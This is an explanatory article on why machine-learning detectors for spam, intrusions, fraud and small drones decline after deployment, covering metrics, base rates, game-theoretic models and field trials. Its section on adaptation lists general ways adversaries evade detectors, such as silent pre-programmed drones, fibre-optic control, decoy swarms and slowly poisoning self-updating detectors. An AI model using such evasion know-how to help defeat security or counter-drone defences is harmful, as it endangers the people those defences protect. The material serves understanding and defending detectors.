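# How machine-learning detectors lose performance after deployment as adversaries adapt

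## What a detector does and how its performance is measured

A machine-learning detector is a program that separates threats from harmless cases. Its builders fit its rule to past examples, whereas older kinds of detectors use rules written by hand. Banks use machine-learning detectors to check card payments, mail providers to check messages, and security firms to look for malware (malicious software). Armies and airports now run them on radar returns, radio signals, sound and video to detect small drones, which are cheap and hard to spot.

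Detectors are tested before deployment, and their measured performance often falls afterward. This fall is called performance decay, whatever its cause. The cause that gets the most attention is that adversaries notice the detector and change what they do. Other causes can produce the same decline, and telling them apart depends on knowing what the performance figures measure.

### Scores, thresholds and alarms

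A detector turns data into a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. *Controller-Only False Confirmation in Passive RF UAV Link Detection* (Upadhyay, Paudyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector simple enough to follow by hand. Its receivers scanned up to twenty slices of the radio spectrum and measured the power in each. The researchers used training scans to fit two bell curves per slice, one for scans with a drone in radio contact with its controller and one for scans without. For each slice of a new scan, the detector takes the logarithm of the ratio of the first curve to the second at the measured power. The score is the sum of these logarithms, and a high score means that the scan resembles the training scans with a drone. A neural network replaces the bell curves with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, but it also produces a score, and somebody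 still has to choose the threshold.

The choice of threshold trades missed threats against false alarms. The detection rate is the share of real threats that raise an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that do. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Researchers who study network intrusions often call them the true-positive rate, or recall, and the false-positive rate. *SoK* (2023), a review of how that field evaluates detectors for industrial systems, gives the formulas.

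Neither rate can be interpreted without knowing which cases it was measured on. Upadhyay and colleagues first trained their detector on two conditions, a linked drone and ordinary background radio. It confirmed a linked drone in 59 of 60 linked scans and in none of the 20 background scans, for a balanced accuracy (the average of the two success rates) of 0.992. They then tested a third condition, a controller switched on with its aircraft switched off, and the detector confirmed a linked drone in 30 of 60 scans. Adding this condition to the training data lowered false confirmations to 35% at a detection rate of 90%. A stricter rule lowered them to 5%, but the detection rate fell to 40% and the detector gave no decision on 42% of all scans.

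Engineers plot the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold to show the possible trade-offs between them. The resulting plot is called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it, the AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen threat scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. The AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

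However, an operator runs a detector at one threshold at a time, and the detection rate at that threshold can be poor even when the AUROC is high. Suppose that the scores of threats and of harmless cases follow two bell curves of equal width, with centres d standard deviations apart. The AUROC is then Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the detection rate at a false-alarm rate f is Φ(Φ⁻¹(f) + d). With d = 2, the AUROC is 0.92, but if the operator can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of harmless cases, the detector catches 37% of threats.

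Real recordings show the same effect. In *EchoHawk*, Shulman (2026) compared two detectors of drone noise on the same audio. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, reached an AUROC of 0.966, and a neural network reached 0.991. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the forest detected 72.3% of the drone clips and the network detected 93.8%. Even that false-alarm rate is high for a detector that runs continuously. Both detectors judged one-second clips, so a microphone running all day would supply 86,400 clips and, at 1%, produce 864 false alarms.

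### Why most alarms can be false

Precision is the fraction of alarms that are true. It measures what an operator who hears an alarm wants to know, which is how likely the alarm is to be real. Neither of the two rates measures this. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate, so it stays low if either one is low. Precision and F1 both depend on how common threats are. People tend to forget this when they read a test result, a mistake that psychologists and statisticians call the base-rate fallacy.

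Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, used the example of a small computer installation that logs 100,000 events a day, two of them break-ins. A detector that caught every break-in but flagged one in a thousand harmless events would raise two true alarms and about 100 false ones each day. Its precision would be about 2% and its F1 about 0.04, even though its AUROC would be at least 0.999.

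Raising precision to two thirds requires a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000. At that rate, lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% reduces precision only from about 67% to 58%. Harmless events outnumber break-ins so heavily that precision depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. Axelsson also drew on studies of control rooms in power stations and paper mills, and judged that most operators would lose all faith in a device whose alarms were false half the time. If operators ignore the alarms, the detector protects nothing, whatever its detection rate. Two decades later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that the base-rate fallacy was still present in the field, which had no shared idea of what a low false-alarm rate would be.

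Records from a working security centre support Axelsson's argument. Zhang (2024), in *Measuring Concept Drift in Malware and Network Intrusion Detection Models*, sorted 14.4 million alerts that a network monitor at a supercomputing centre raised between December 2020 and July 2022. Only 1,114 of them, or 0.01%, came from successful attacks. About 27% came from attacks that the centre blocked. Another 49% were what analysts call benign triggers, in which the monitor matched its rule correctly but the event had an innocent explanation, such as a weak encryption key on a machine about to be retired. Zhang could not explain the remaining 24%. The monitor's precision could therefore be about 0.01% or about 27%, depending on whether blocked attacks count as threats.

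Precision can also fall because break-ins become rarer, even if the detector and the attackers' methods stay the same. If break-ins at Axelsson's installation halved to one a day, precision at a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 would fall from 67% to 50%. Precision would also fall if the detector itself deterred half the attackers.

### The sensors that look for small drones

Drone detectors get their data from four main kinds of sensor, which the U.S. Department of Defense describes in *Counter-UAS Operations* (UAS stands for unmanned aircraft system). Each kind relies on a different physical signal, so each has its own blind spots.

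A radar sends out radio waves and measures the reflections, which give an object's distance, direction and speed. Rai, Alex and Chattopadhyay (2026) note in *Multi-Target Micro-Motion Parameter Estimation using MIMO-FMCW Radar with Limited Measurements* that small drones reflect about as strongly as birds. A drone's propeller helps to tell them apart. The distance from the radar to a blade tip is roughly R + vt + l cos θ cos(Ωt + φ). The first two terms describe the drone's body at range R and speed v. The last describes a blade of length l turning at rate Ω, seen at elevation θ from a starting angle φ. The blade's rotation adds a fast, regular flutter to the frequency of the echo, which engineers call micro-Doppler. Engineers use machine learning where the flutter is faint or scrambled. Liyanage, Kurukulasuriya and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of sUAS in Urban Environments using Multi-Antenna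 Micro-Doppler Radar*, fed patterns from rotor echoes to a neural network and reached 86% accuracy across five types of drone with no direct line of sight. Training cannot help when there is no echo. The curve of the Earth hides low-flying objects from a distant radar on the ground, which is one reason Ukraine wants radars on aircraft, as UNITED24 Media reported in *Russia Sends Hundreds of Drones and Missiles at Ukraine a Day* (2026).

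A radio-frequency receiver picks up the signals that pass between a drone and its pilot, without transmitting anything itself. These signals are typically a control link that hops among narrow channels and a video link that fills one wide band. The simplest systems compare them with a library of known signatures. Neural networks can instead learn the distinguishing features from recordings, and *Compact convolutional neural networks for AI-based drone detection system* (2026) puts the accuracy of published networks of one common design above 95%. A drone that flies itself may send little or nothing for the receiver to detect, and *Radar and Acoustic Sensor Fusion using a Transformer Encoder* (2025) states that encryption and frequency hopping also make these receivers less effective.

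Microphones pick up the sound of the propellers. A two-bladed rotor turning 6,000 times a minute pushes the air 200 times a second, which makes a tone at 200 hertz and fainter ones at 400, 600 and so on. A generator or truck engine makes a similar series of tones at a lower pitch. Shulman's neural network used spectrograms, which plot pitch against time, so it had the whole pattern of tones, while the random forest had only a short list of summary numbers. Its 93.8% should be treated with some caution because the harmless sounds in that test were speech and everyday noises, and the vehicles that a microphone in the field would have to reject were not deliberately included. Microphones also have a short range because sound loses six decibels with each doubling of distance, the higher tones fade first, and wind noise masks what remains.

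Detection with ordinary or infrared cameras relies almost entirely on machine learning. A network trained on labelled images finds drones by shape, size and colour. It needs a clear view, and the drone must be large enough in the image to fill some pixels. At long range the body and blades blur into a speck, a problem that *EventRadar* (2026) tries to solve with a different kind of optical sensor. *UAS Detection Technical Considerations*, from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, says that radar and radio receivers usually give the first alert, while cameras and microphones are mainly used to confirm it. It also warns that detection technology can go out of date quickly because drones change so fast.

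### From detection to interception

An alarm brings nothing down. Someone, or some further program, has to classify the object as hostile, follow it long enough to aim, and then hit it or jam it. Each step works only on what the step before has passed along, so the chance of success is a product:

P(interception) = P(detected) × P(classified, if detected) × P(tracked, if classified) × P(stopped, if tracked)

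In an invented example, a defender detects 95% of incoming drones, classifies 95% of those correctly, tracks 90% of what remains and stops 85% of the drones it tracks. It therefore stops 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85, or about 69%, of incoming drones. If the attacker switches to a faster drone that the interceptors often fail to catch, and the last rate drops to 60%, the defender stops about 49% of incoming drones, even though its detectors work as well as before. The detection rate alone would have to fall from 95% to about 67% to cause the same loss.

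The published figure is usually the interception rate, the share of launched drones or missiles that the defender reports as shot down or suppressed. The rate does not distinguish between those two outcomes or show whether a shortage of interceptors lowered it. UNITED24 Media put the price of a PAC-3 missile at $5 million and that of a Shahed-type drone (a long-range one-way attack drone of Iranian design, which Russia builds as the Geran series) at $100,000. A defender with few PAC-3 missiles may well detect a drone and choose not to fire.

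The steps also share a limited amount of time, so a detector can score well in a test and still raise its alarm too late for the steps that follow. Upadhyay and colleagues timed their full radio scan at 83 seconds and a shortened one at 29. A small drone flying at 15 metres a second covers about 1.2 kilometres during the full scan and 430 metres during the shortened one.

### Drift and adaptation

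Drift is any change over time in the data that a detector receives. Adaptation is a change that an adversary makes in response to the detector or the defence it serves. Most adaptation appears as drift, but much drift involves no adversary, and Zhang allows for both organic change and deliberate action. Rain, for example, can change the images that a drone detector receives. In *Investigation of UAV Detection in Images with Complex Backgrounds and Rainy Artifacts*, Munir, Siddiqui and Anwar trained networks on clear pictures of drones and then added artificial rain to the test pictures. Scores fell, and the networks missed drones that they had found in the same pictures without the rain. A manufacturer that changes its radio chip to save money could unintentionally reduce a radio detector's performance in the same way.

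A detector can perform worse after deployment than in testing because the test was flawed, even if no adversary has adapted. *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (Shulman, 2026) examined a public collection of drone radio signals made by cutting a handful of long recordings into many short pieces. If pieces of one recording appear in both the training set and the test set, a program can score well by recognising the recording rather than the drone. When the pieces were mixed in this way, a program told two drone models apart with a macro-F1 (F1 averaged over the classes) of 0.74. When whole recordings were held back for the test, it scored 0.46, no better than guessing. Scores for the simpler task of detecting whether any drone was present barely fell, but the collection had only one background recording, so it could not test that task cleanly. A buyer who relied on the 0.74 figure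 would see performance drop sharply on the day of installation.

A fall in performance doesn't by itself reveal the cause, but timing is therefore one clue. A change in the attackers' behavior is also good evidence of adaptation if it makes their own job harder and would be pointless without the detector. Comparison helps too, when a similar place has no detector and its attackers haven't changed their behavior.

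None of the accuracy figures above says anything about adaptation, because the people who produced them ran fixed tests, on threats that they collected or designed without regard to the detector. In an adaptive test the attacker may study the detector and change the attack in response. Outside the laboratory, adversaries have broadly six ways to respond:

- Suppress the signal. A drone follows a stored route with its radio off.
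- Imitate something harmless. An intruder logs in with a stolen password and looks like the employee who owns it.
- Switch to a method that the sensor cannot sense. A pilot steers through an optical fibre, which gives a radio receiver nothing to receive.
- Overload the defence with numbers or decoys. An attacker sends many cheap drones at once, some with no warhead, and each takes up a share of the defender's attention and ammunition.
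- Move elsewhere. A fraudster drops the bank that screens its payments and tries one that does not.
- Attack the sensor. An army shells a radar station, or an intruder slowly accustoms a self-updating detector to illicit activity until it passes for normal.

These adaptations affect the measurements differently. Suppression and imitation directly lower the measured detection rate, but only if someone learns of the misses. After attackers switch methods, the detection rate against the old method can stay high for years while fewer and fewer of them use it. Overload may leave detection unchanged and instead impair the last steps of responding to alarms. Displacement, in which attackers move elsewhere, is the hardest to see from the detector's own records, because alarms fall, the detection rate holds steady, and the losses appear in someone else's accounts.

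## Mathematical models of detectors facing adversaries who adapt

Mathematical models can isolate the effect of adaptation because they leave out the weather, shortages and changes in counting that complicate real records. Three of the main models are games between a defender who builds a detector and an attacker who responds to it. Another, performative prediction, leaves out the attacker's motives and describes only how the data change when the detector changes. All of them describe how much an attacker can gain by adapting and how much of the loss the defender can recover. Estimating how long this takes requires a separate, simple calculation based on how quickly attackers take up a new method.

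### The spam filter game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) introduced the oldest of these models, which treats spam filtering as a game between two players, Classifier and Adversary. Adversary can alter spam but not legitimate mail. Each change has a cost, and each spam message that gets through earns a fixed reward. Adversary therefore looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that would get a message past the filter, and makes them only if they cost less than the reward. Each player knows the other's costs and rewards, and Adversary also knows the filter.

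Game theorists normally look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Dalvi and colleagues proved that one exists if every change to a message either lowers Adversary's utility by one unit or is impossible. They judged that finding one was infeasible in general because there are too many possible filters. Ten yes-or-no features allow 1,024 different messages, and so 2 to the power of 1,024 different filters. They instead had the players take turns. Classifier trains a filter on unaltered mail, Adversary makes its best response, and Classifier adjusts the filter in response.

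The experiment used 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. In one version, Adversary could add words at a cost of 1 each, for a reward of 20. The filter missed 94 spam messages before Adversary adapted, all 481 afterward, and 93 after Classifier responded. The detection rate fell from 80% to zero, then returned to 81%, while false alarms fell from two to none. In another version, Adversary could only replace words with synonyms. The filter then missed 408 spam messages, and Classifier's response reduced this to 164, a partial recovery.

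Classifier recovers by doing Adversary's calculation itself. For each incoming message, it works out which original spam messages Adversary would have turned into that one, then adds their probabilities to find how likely the message is if it is spam. This works only because Classifier knows exactly what each change costs Adversary. The recovery therefore shows what a perfectly informed defender could do, and a mail provider could probably do less.

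Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for many rounds and, for simplicity, had Adversary treat every filter as the original kind. In the version with added words, the players never settled. Adversary filled each round's spam with words that had looked innocent in the previous round, so the filter learned to treat them as signs of spam. Adversary then stopped using them, the filter went back to treating them as innocent, and Classifier's average payoff alternated between two values. In *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton started from the same pattern, in which classifiers succeed at first and then degrade, and studied whether such a game can settle.

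### A defender who commits first

*Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) models spam filtering as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other sees it before responding. The mail provider commits to a filter and the senders respond, so the provider chooses the filter that will do best after they have responded. This order reflects a spammer's ability to test messages against a filter before sending them in bulk.

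Brückner and Scheffer also rejected the assumption, common in earlier work, that the attacker wants to harm the defender as much as possible. A fraudster wants money and doesn't care about the detector's error rate, so a defender who plans for pure malice can be too pessimistic.

Their filter gives each message x the score w·x, where w is a list of weights, and a high score means spam. The sender's penalty for changing a message grows with the square of the distance the message moves, so the most efficient way to lower the score is to move directly against w. If the sender's loss rises in proportion to the score, every message moves by the same amount. The best filter is then an ordinary one with uneven safety margins, 1 + κ on the spam side and 1 − κ on the legitimate side, and κ shrinks as the penalty for changes increases. In a related version of the game, Brückner and Scheffer raised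 this penalty 256-fold, and the sender's best response fell from about 32 added or deleted words per spam message to fewer than two.

They then trained filters on small samples of old mail and tested them on later mail. On three of four collections, each covering several years, the best game-based filters had higher F1 scores than ordinary ones. On the fourth, which covered only a few months of 2007, most methods did about equally well. This fits the theory, since the senders had little time to change. But the advantage also shrank when the researchers used more training data, so some of it may have come from greater caution with small samples rather than from anticipating spammers.

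### How far to move the threshold

In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) worked out the defender's best move for a broad class of cost functions. The defender, called Jury, publishes a classifier. Contestant, who represents everyone Jury judges, honest or not, can then change their features at a cost before being classified. Acceptance is worth 2 more to Contestant than rejection, so Contestant changes only if the change costs less than 2.

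Suppose, for example, that an attacker gains 10 by getting past a detector and loses 2 for each unit by which it lowers its score. It will lower its score by at most 5 units, because a larger change would lose it more than 10. Suppose also that harmless cases score 40 on average and threats score 60, both with a standard deviation of 5, and that the detector raises an alarm at 52.

| Threshold | Who adapts | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
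|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | Nobody | 94.5% | 0.8% |
| 52 | Attackers | 72.6% | 0.8% |
| 47 | Attackers | 94.5% | 8.1% |
| 47 | Attackers and harmless people | 94.5% | 0.8% |

Threats that would have scored between 52 and 57 now score below the threshold, and the detector misses more than a quarter of all threats. The defender can catch them again by lowering the threshold by the same 5 units, but the detector then flags 808 of every 10,000 harmless cases instead of 82. When threats are rare, precision depends mostly on the false-alarm rate, so this change could make the alarms nearly useless.

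False alarms return to their old level if harmless people can adapt at the same cost as adversaries. Hardt and colleagues had this situation in mind, with examples such as school admissions. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) gives the general result for linear costs, which is that the shifted threshold classifies everyone after they adapt exactly as the old threshold did before. In the example, though, about 7% of harmless people must each incur a cost of up to 10 to avoid an alarm. Birds and passing trucks cannot adapt to a drone detector, so its operator is left with the 8.1% false-alarm rate.

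Hardt and colleagues extended the threshold rule to separable costs, where the cost of a change is how much more the new state costs than the old one. Jury's best classifier then accepts anything whose cost to fake reaches a cut-off, and their algorithm finds a nearly optimal cut-off from a reasonable number of examples. They also proved that the problem is NP-hard for more general costs, which means that no known method solves every case in a practical amount of time. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) strengthens this result by showing that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient method can always find even a local optimum, a classifier that no small change would improve. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) shows that a defender can become unable to learn a good classifier from examples once people respond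 to it, even when people's costs are very simple. This problem does not arise for linear classifiers with ordinary distance-based costs, or for separable costs. These are worst-case theorems, so a particular spam filter may be much easier to improve.

### Predictions that change the data

In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues proposed performative prediction, a framework for any prediction that affects what it predicts. According to the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), it differs from game-theoretic models because it assumes that the data respond smoothly to the deployed model and does not represent what individual people want. The defender deploys a detector with settings θ, and the data then follow a distribution D(θ). The defender retrains on the new data, deploys the result, and repeats. A detector is performatively stable if it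 is already the best one for the data that result from deploying it, so retraining leaves it unchanged.

Whether retraining reaches a stable point depends on how strongly the data respond to changes in the detector. Suppose a detector has one setting, θ, and the latest threat data have an average of 10 + kθ. At each retraining, the defender resets θ to that average. If k is 0.5 and θ starts at 0, retraining gives 10, 15, 17.5 and so on toward 20. If k is −1, θ keeps alternating between 10 and 0, much like the alternation in the spam game. If k is 1.5, retraining gives 10, 25, 47.5 and ever larger numbers. The general condition for reaching a stable point is that εβ/γ must be less than 1. Here ε is the largest change in the data per unit of change in the detector, β measures how sensitive the training problem is to the data, and γ measures how sharply the training error rises away from its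 minimum. In the example, ε is the size of k, and β and γ are both 1.

Retraining can converge to a detector that performs badly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which εβ/γ is between one half and 1, so retraining converges, but it converges to the setting with the highest error. Retraining fits the detector to the latest data and ignores how the new detector will change that data. A team therefore cannot conclude that its detector works well just because retraining no longer changes it.

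The original model also includes only those changes in the data that the detector causes. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) adds changes with outside causes, so it comes closer to distinguishing adaptation from other drift. In the example, the 10 would then change from month to month. If it rose steadily, the defender would always lag behind, even with a k of 0.5.

### Secrecy, costs and more than one attacker

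The games assume that the attacker knows how the detector works. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called this assumption unrealistic and studied how attackers could learn enough about a filter from outside to evade it. Hardt and colleagues pointed out that keeping a detector secret may not protect it, because details can leak and outsiders can often infer them from its decisions.

Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, found that keeping a classifier secret can even increase the defender's mistakes. In their model, people cannot see the current classifier and respond to a weighted average of past ones. Each step back in time multiplies the weight by γ, a number between 0 and 1 that is unrelated to the γ of performative prediction. Depending on the case, the defender can make 1/(1 − γ) times as many mistakes as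 with a published classifier, or k times as many, where k is the largest number of different starting points that can end up looking the same. If γ is 0.9, the first factor is 10. The extra mistakes arise because people who guess wrong sometimes make changes that gain them nothing, and the defender can no longer infer their starting points from where they end up. The proof assumes the worst possible sequence of people and a defender who does not randomise. Secrecy could still help an ordinary defender, for instance by delaying attackers, a benefit the model does not count.

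Errors in estimating the attacker's costs matter at least as much. In the threshold example, suppose the attacker's cost falls from 2 to 1 per unit after the defender has moved the threshold to 47. The attacker can now move 10 units, and the detection rate falls back to 72.6%. To restore it, the defender would have to lower the threshold to 42, and the detector would then flag 34% of harmless cases.

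Hardt and colleagues tested how much such errors hurt their own method. Using 7,076 posts from a Brazilian review site, half of them spam, they gave their algorithm deliberately wrong assumptions about how hard each change would be for spammers. It still beat a standard classifier once spammers gamed the system even slightly. The result is encouraging, but the researchers simulated the gaming, and the true difficulty of each change was a variation on what the algorithm assumed. A real spammer might find a much easier change that nobody had thought to include.

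The detector itself can also change prices. Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh (2026), in *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty*, give the example of American colleges that made admission tests optional during the COVID-19 pandemic. Demand and prices for test preparation fell, and families spent more on essay coaching. In their two-stage model, the first classifier affects the later costs of gaming in a way the defender can only partly foresee. A defender who plans for this accepts somewhat worse results in the first stage and does better in the second, partly because the first classifier changes later costs in a way that limits gaming. Alhanouti and colleagues tested this on synthetic data and on simulations built from admissions statistics. The same mechanism could work against a drone defence. Blocking one type of drone increases demand for the alternative,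 and mass production may then make it cheaper.

Real defenders also face many attackers with different habits and budgets, whereas Brückner and Scheffer merged all senders, honest and dishonest, into a single player. For *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (2026), researchers trained detectors of online influence campaigns against simulated operators, then froze each detector and trained new operators to evade it. A detector trained against one type of operator missed 31% of the activity of new operators of that type, but 41% and 64% for two other types. The researchers' full training method kept the miss rate between 18% and 23% for all three. Testing a detector against only one type of attacker can therefore make its miss rate look about half as high as it would be against another type.

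When several banks each retrain their own fraud detector against the same fraudsters, each bank's update changes the data that the others receive. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) cites an earlier result that such a group settles if the square root of the sum of the banks' squared εβ/γ values is less than 1. If each bank's value is 0.4, six banks satisfy this condition and seven do not. The paper also proves a result without this condition, for any number of defenders. If every defender uses a learning method whose average error approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight, a random draw from all the detectors deployed so far is stable. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026) studies the harder setting in which all defenders retrain at once and replace their old detectors outright, and treats the loss of stability as a phase transition.

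### When attackers leave the measured features

All these games fix the set of features in advance. The attacker can change the values of the features but cannot invent a new kind of attack, and the defender cannot add a sensor. Dalvi and colleagues left new features to future work and expected that people would always have to intervene regularly to keep such classifiers working.

Real attackers probably break this assumption more often than any other. Suppose the attacker in the threshold example finds a new way to lower its score that costs only 0.5 per unit. It can now lower its score by 20 units, so the defender would need a threshold of 32, and the detector would flag 94.5% of harmless cases. The defender's only sensible choice is to stop relying on that score. For a drone steered through an optical fibre, a radio receiver has no score to adjust.

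Total variation distance (TV), a measure of how different two kinds of data are, limits how well any detector can tell threats from harmless cases. It is the largest difference, over all sets of observations, between the probability that a threat falls in the set and the probability that a harmless case does. TV is 0 if the two kinds are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap. The observations that trigger an alarm are one such set, so the detection rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most TV. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) traces this inequality to Le Cam's lemma, a result in statistics.

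The limit on the AUROC follows directly. At a false-alarm rate f, the detection rate is at most f + TV, and it can never exceed 1. The highest possible ROC curve therefore rises from TV to 1 as f goes from 0 to 1 − TV, and stays at 1 from there on. The area under the sloping part is TV(1 − TV) + (1 − TV)²/2, and the area under the flat part is TV. Together they give:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) proves this limit on AUROC for any detector and any two distributions, and shows that the limit is sometimes reached. If an attacker makes threats more like harmless cases, so that TV falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the highest possible AUROC falls from 0.82 to 0.68. The loss is greater at a fixed false-alarm rate of 1%, where no detector could catch more than 41% of threats before the change or 21% after it. For the fibre-guided drone and the radio receiver,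 TV is essentially zero, so the AUROC limit is 0.5.

Most detectors do worse than the limit allows. In the earlier example of two equal bell curves, TV is 0.68, which allows an AUROC of up to 0.95 and a detection rate of up to 69% at 1% false alarms. The actual AUROC was 0.92, and the detection rate was 37%.

A defender can overcome a low limit by collecting more data. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) notes that the limit applies to each observation, and that TV for a group of independent observations rises toward 1 as the group grows. Its example is judging a social media account by many posts instead of one. If the distributions are bell curves with a TV of 0.2 for one observation, the TV for 100 independent observations is 0.99. However, successive seconds of sound from one drone are far from independent, and a fast drone may be in range for only a few seconds.

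Adding another sensor can also raise TV and never lowers it. The attacker usually has to give something up to lower TV. A drone that flew exactly like a bird might be hard to tell from one, but it might be a poor weapon. The limit describes how well any detector could do at a given TV. The games model what the attacker gives up by lowering TV, which determines how far it will go.

### How the decline looks over time

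Attackers rarely all change at once, as the spammer does in the game of Dalvi and colleagues. While old and new variants of a threat circulate together, the overall detection rate is an average of the rates on each. Suppose that a share p of threats uses the new variant. Out of N threats, the detector catches (1 − p)N × D_old of the old variant and pN × D_new of the new one, where D_old and D_new are its detection rates on each. Dividing by N gives the mixture formula:

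D = (1 − p) × D_old + p × D_new

The overall rate can therefore fall a long way even though the detector performs as well as before on each variant. If D_old is 95% and D_new is 40%, D is 89.5% when a tenth of the threats are new and 67.5% when half are.

The shape of the decline depends on how p grows. If attackers copy one another, the new variant spreads slowly while few use it, fastest when about half do, and slowly again when few are left to switch. This gives the logistic curve p = 1/(1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))), where r is the speed of copying and t₀ is the time at which half have switched. The detection rate falls along a matching S-shaped curve, with the steepest drop at t₀, when it falls by r(D_old − D_new)/4 per unit of time.

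A defender can respond by raising D_new, the detection rate on the new variant. The table continues the example with r = 1 per month and t₀ at month 6. Its last column adds an update that raises D_new from 40% to 85%. The update spreads across the defender's sites along a similar curve and reaches half of them in month 10.

| Month | Share of new variant | Detection rate without an answer | Detection rate with an answer |
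|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 95% | 95% |
| 3 | 5% | 92% | 92% |
| 6 | 50% | 68% | 68% |
| 8 | 88% | 47% | 51% |
| 10 | 98% | 41% | 63% |
| 12 | 99.8% | 40% | 80% |
| 15 | nearly 100% | 40% | 85% |

In the first three months, the detection rate falls by less than three percentage points, which a defender could easily mistake for noise. By month 6, it is falling by almost 14 points a month. The defender's response stops the decline at about 51% and eventually raises the rate to 85%, below the original 95%. A defender who measured only in months 0 and 15 would see a modest loss and miss the much larger drop in between.

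A good detector may speed up the switch to a new variant. Suppose only attackers who get through continue, and each keeps its method. In every round, 60% of the new variant gets through but only 5% of the old, so the ratio of new to old grows twelvefold. A variant that starts at 1% of threats would reach 11% after one round, 59% after two and 95% after three. If the detector caught only 80% of the old variant, the ratio would triple each round, and the new variant would still be at about 21% after three. Not all attackers spread this way. An army that orders new drones from a factory changes its mix according to a production schedule, and a single order could turn the S-shaped decline into a sudden drop.

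The mixture formula also helps to find the cause of a decline. If the detection rate on each variant stays constant while the shares change, the whole loss comes from the change in shares. If the rate on an unchanged variant falls, there must be another cause, perhaps worn-out equipment or a shortage of crews. Defenders need each variant's true share of threats for this, and its share of their alarms is misleading. When half of all threats in the example are new, the new variant accounts for only 30% of the alarms, because the detector misses most of it.

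Analysts who know the true shares and the overall rate, but not the rate for each variant, can assume a value for D_old and solve the formula for D_new, for instance to estimate how a defence performs against jet-powered drones. When the new variant is rare, the estimate is very sensitive to errors in D_old. If 20% of threats are new and the overall rate is 84%, a D_old of 95% implies a D_new of 40%. If D_old is really 93%, D_new is 48%, so a two-point error in D_old causes an eight-point error in D_new.

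## Controlled tests with fixed and with adapting attackers

Mathematical models can show why a detection rate falls when attackers adapt, but the size of the fall has to be measured. Controlled tests are a good way to measure it because the testers know where every threat is. The best-known public trials of drone detectors have used fixed attackers. Some researchers have also tested detectors against attackers who adapt, and the detectors have done far worse.

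### Field trials of drone detectors

In September 2021, INTERPOL and the Norwegian police tested 17 counter-drone systems for three days at Oslo's Gardermoen airport while air traffic continued. INTERPOL's report (2022) describes 61 tests. On each drone flight, a system could earn up to 255 points for the information it gave its operator. Detecting the drone was worth 50 points and placing it within 100 metres another 50, while details such as speed, model and the pilot's position made up the rest. The organisers deducted points for slow detection, lost tracks and false alarms, then added 200 to every total.

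A system lost only 3 points for each false alarm, so it could raise 16 on one flight and still lose fewer points than it gained by detecting the drone. This penalty seems far too lenient for an airport, where an alarm can close a runway.

Seven systems, mainly radio receivers, took part in the passive-sensor tests. The organisers credited them with detecting the drone in 19 of 20 results, after 0 to 96 seconds. But the drones were easy to detect, because the organisers had chosen six common models and the radio receivers already had the most popular drones' signatures in their libraries. INTERPOL acknowledges that modified or custom-built drones might have produced different results. Because of rain, the radars and multi-sensor systems were tested only against the largest model, which weighs 3.8 kilograms. The smallest weighs 249 grams and is probably much harder for radar to detect.

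The system with the highest multi-sensor average, 399, recorded no detection on its third flight, and the organisers averaged only the other two flights. Counting the third flight as zero would lower the system's average to 266 and move it from first to third of seven systems.

Nobody in the exercise tried to avoid detection. Police pilots flew simple routes, and the suppliers' own trained staff operated the detectors. INTERPOL kept the routes simple because the organisers assumed that most intruders were careless people with ordinary drones. Monitoring at the airport in July 2021 had found 32 unauthorised drones making 125 illegal flights. The organisers also acknowledged that a skilled intruder with hostile intent would most likely get past any commercial system.

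The European Union funded a more general test method through a project named COURAGEOUS, because an exercise at one airport cannot show what a prison or a stadium should buy. Savage (2023), who covered a trial of the method at a Belgian barracks for the defence publisher Janes, writes that it was needed partly because several companies were claiming detection rates of 90% or 95%. European standards bodies published the method in 2024 as CWA 18150.

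*Standardized Evaluation of Counter-Drone Systems* (2025), by members of the project, explains how the method turns a flight into a score. A GPS logger on the drone records its true path. The testers then count the seconds when the detector had a track that matched the drone, the seconds when it had none, and the seconds of false tracks, which matched nothing. Suppose a drone flies for 300 seconds, the detector follows it for the last 240, and a false track appears for 60. The detection rate is 240/300, or 80%, and precision is also 80%. At 15 metres a second, the drone covers 900 metres before the detector finds it. The detection rate would be the same if the detector found the drone at once and lost it for the last minute, which might matter much less. The method therefore also measures response time. It scales each result from 0 to 1, and buyers weight the results by their own priorities.

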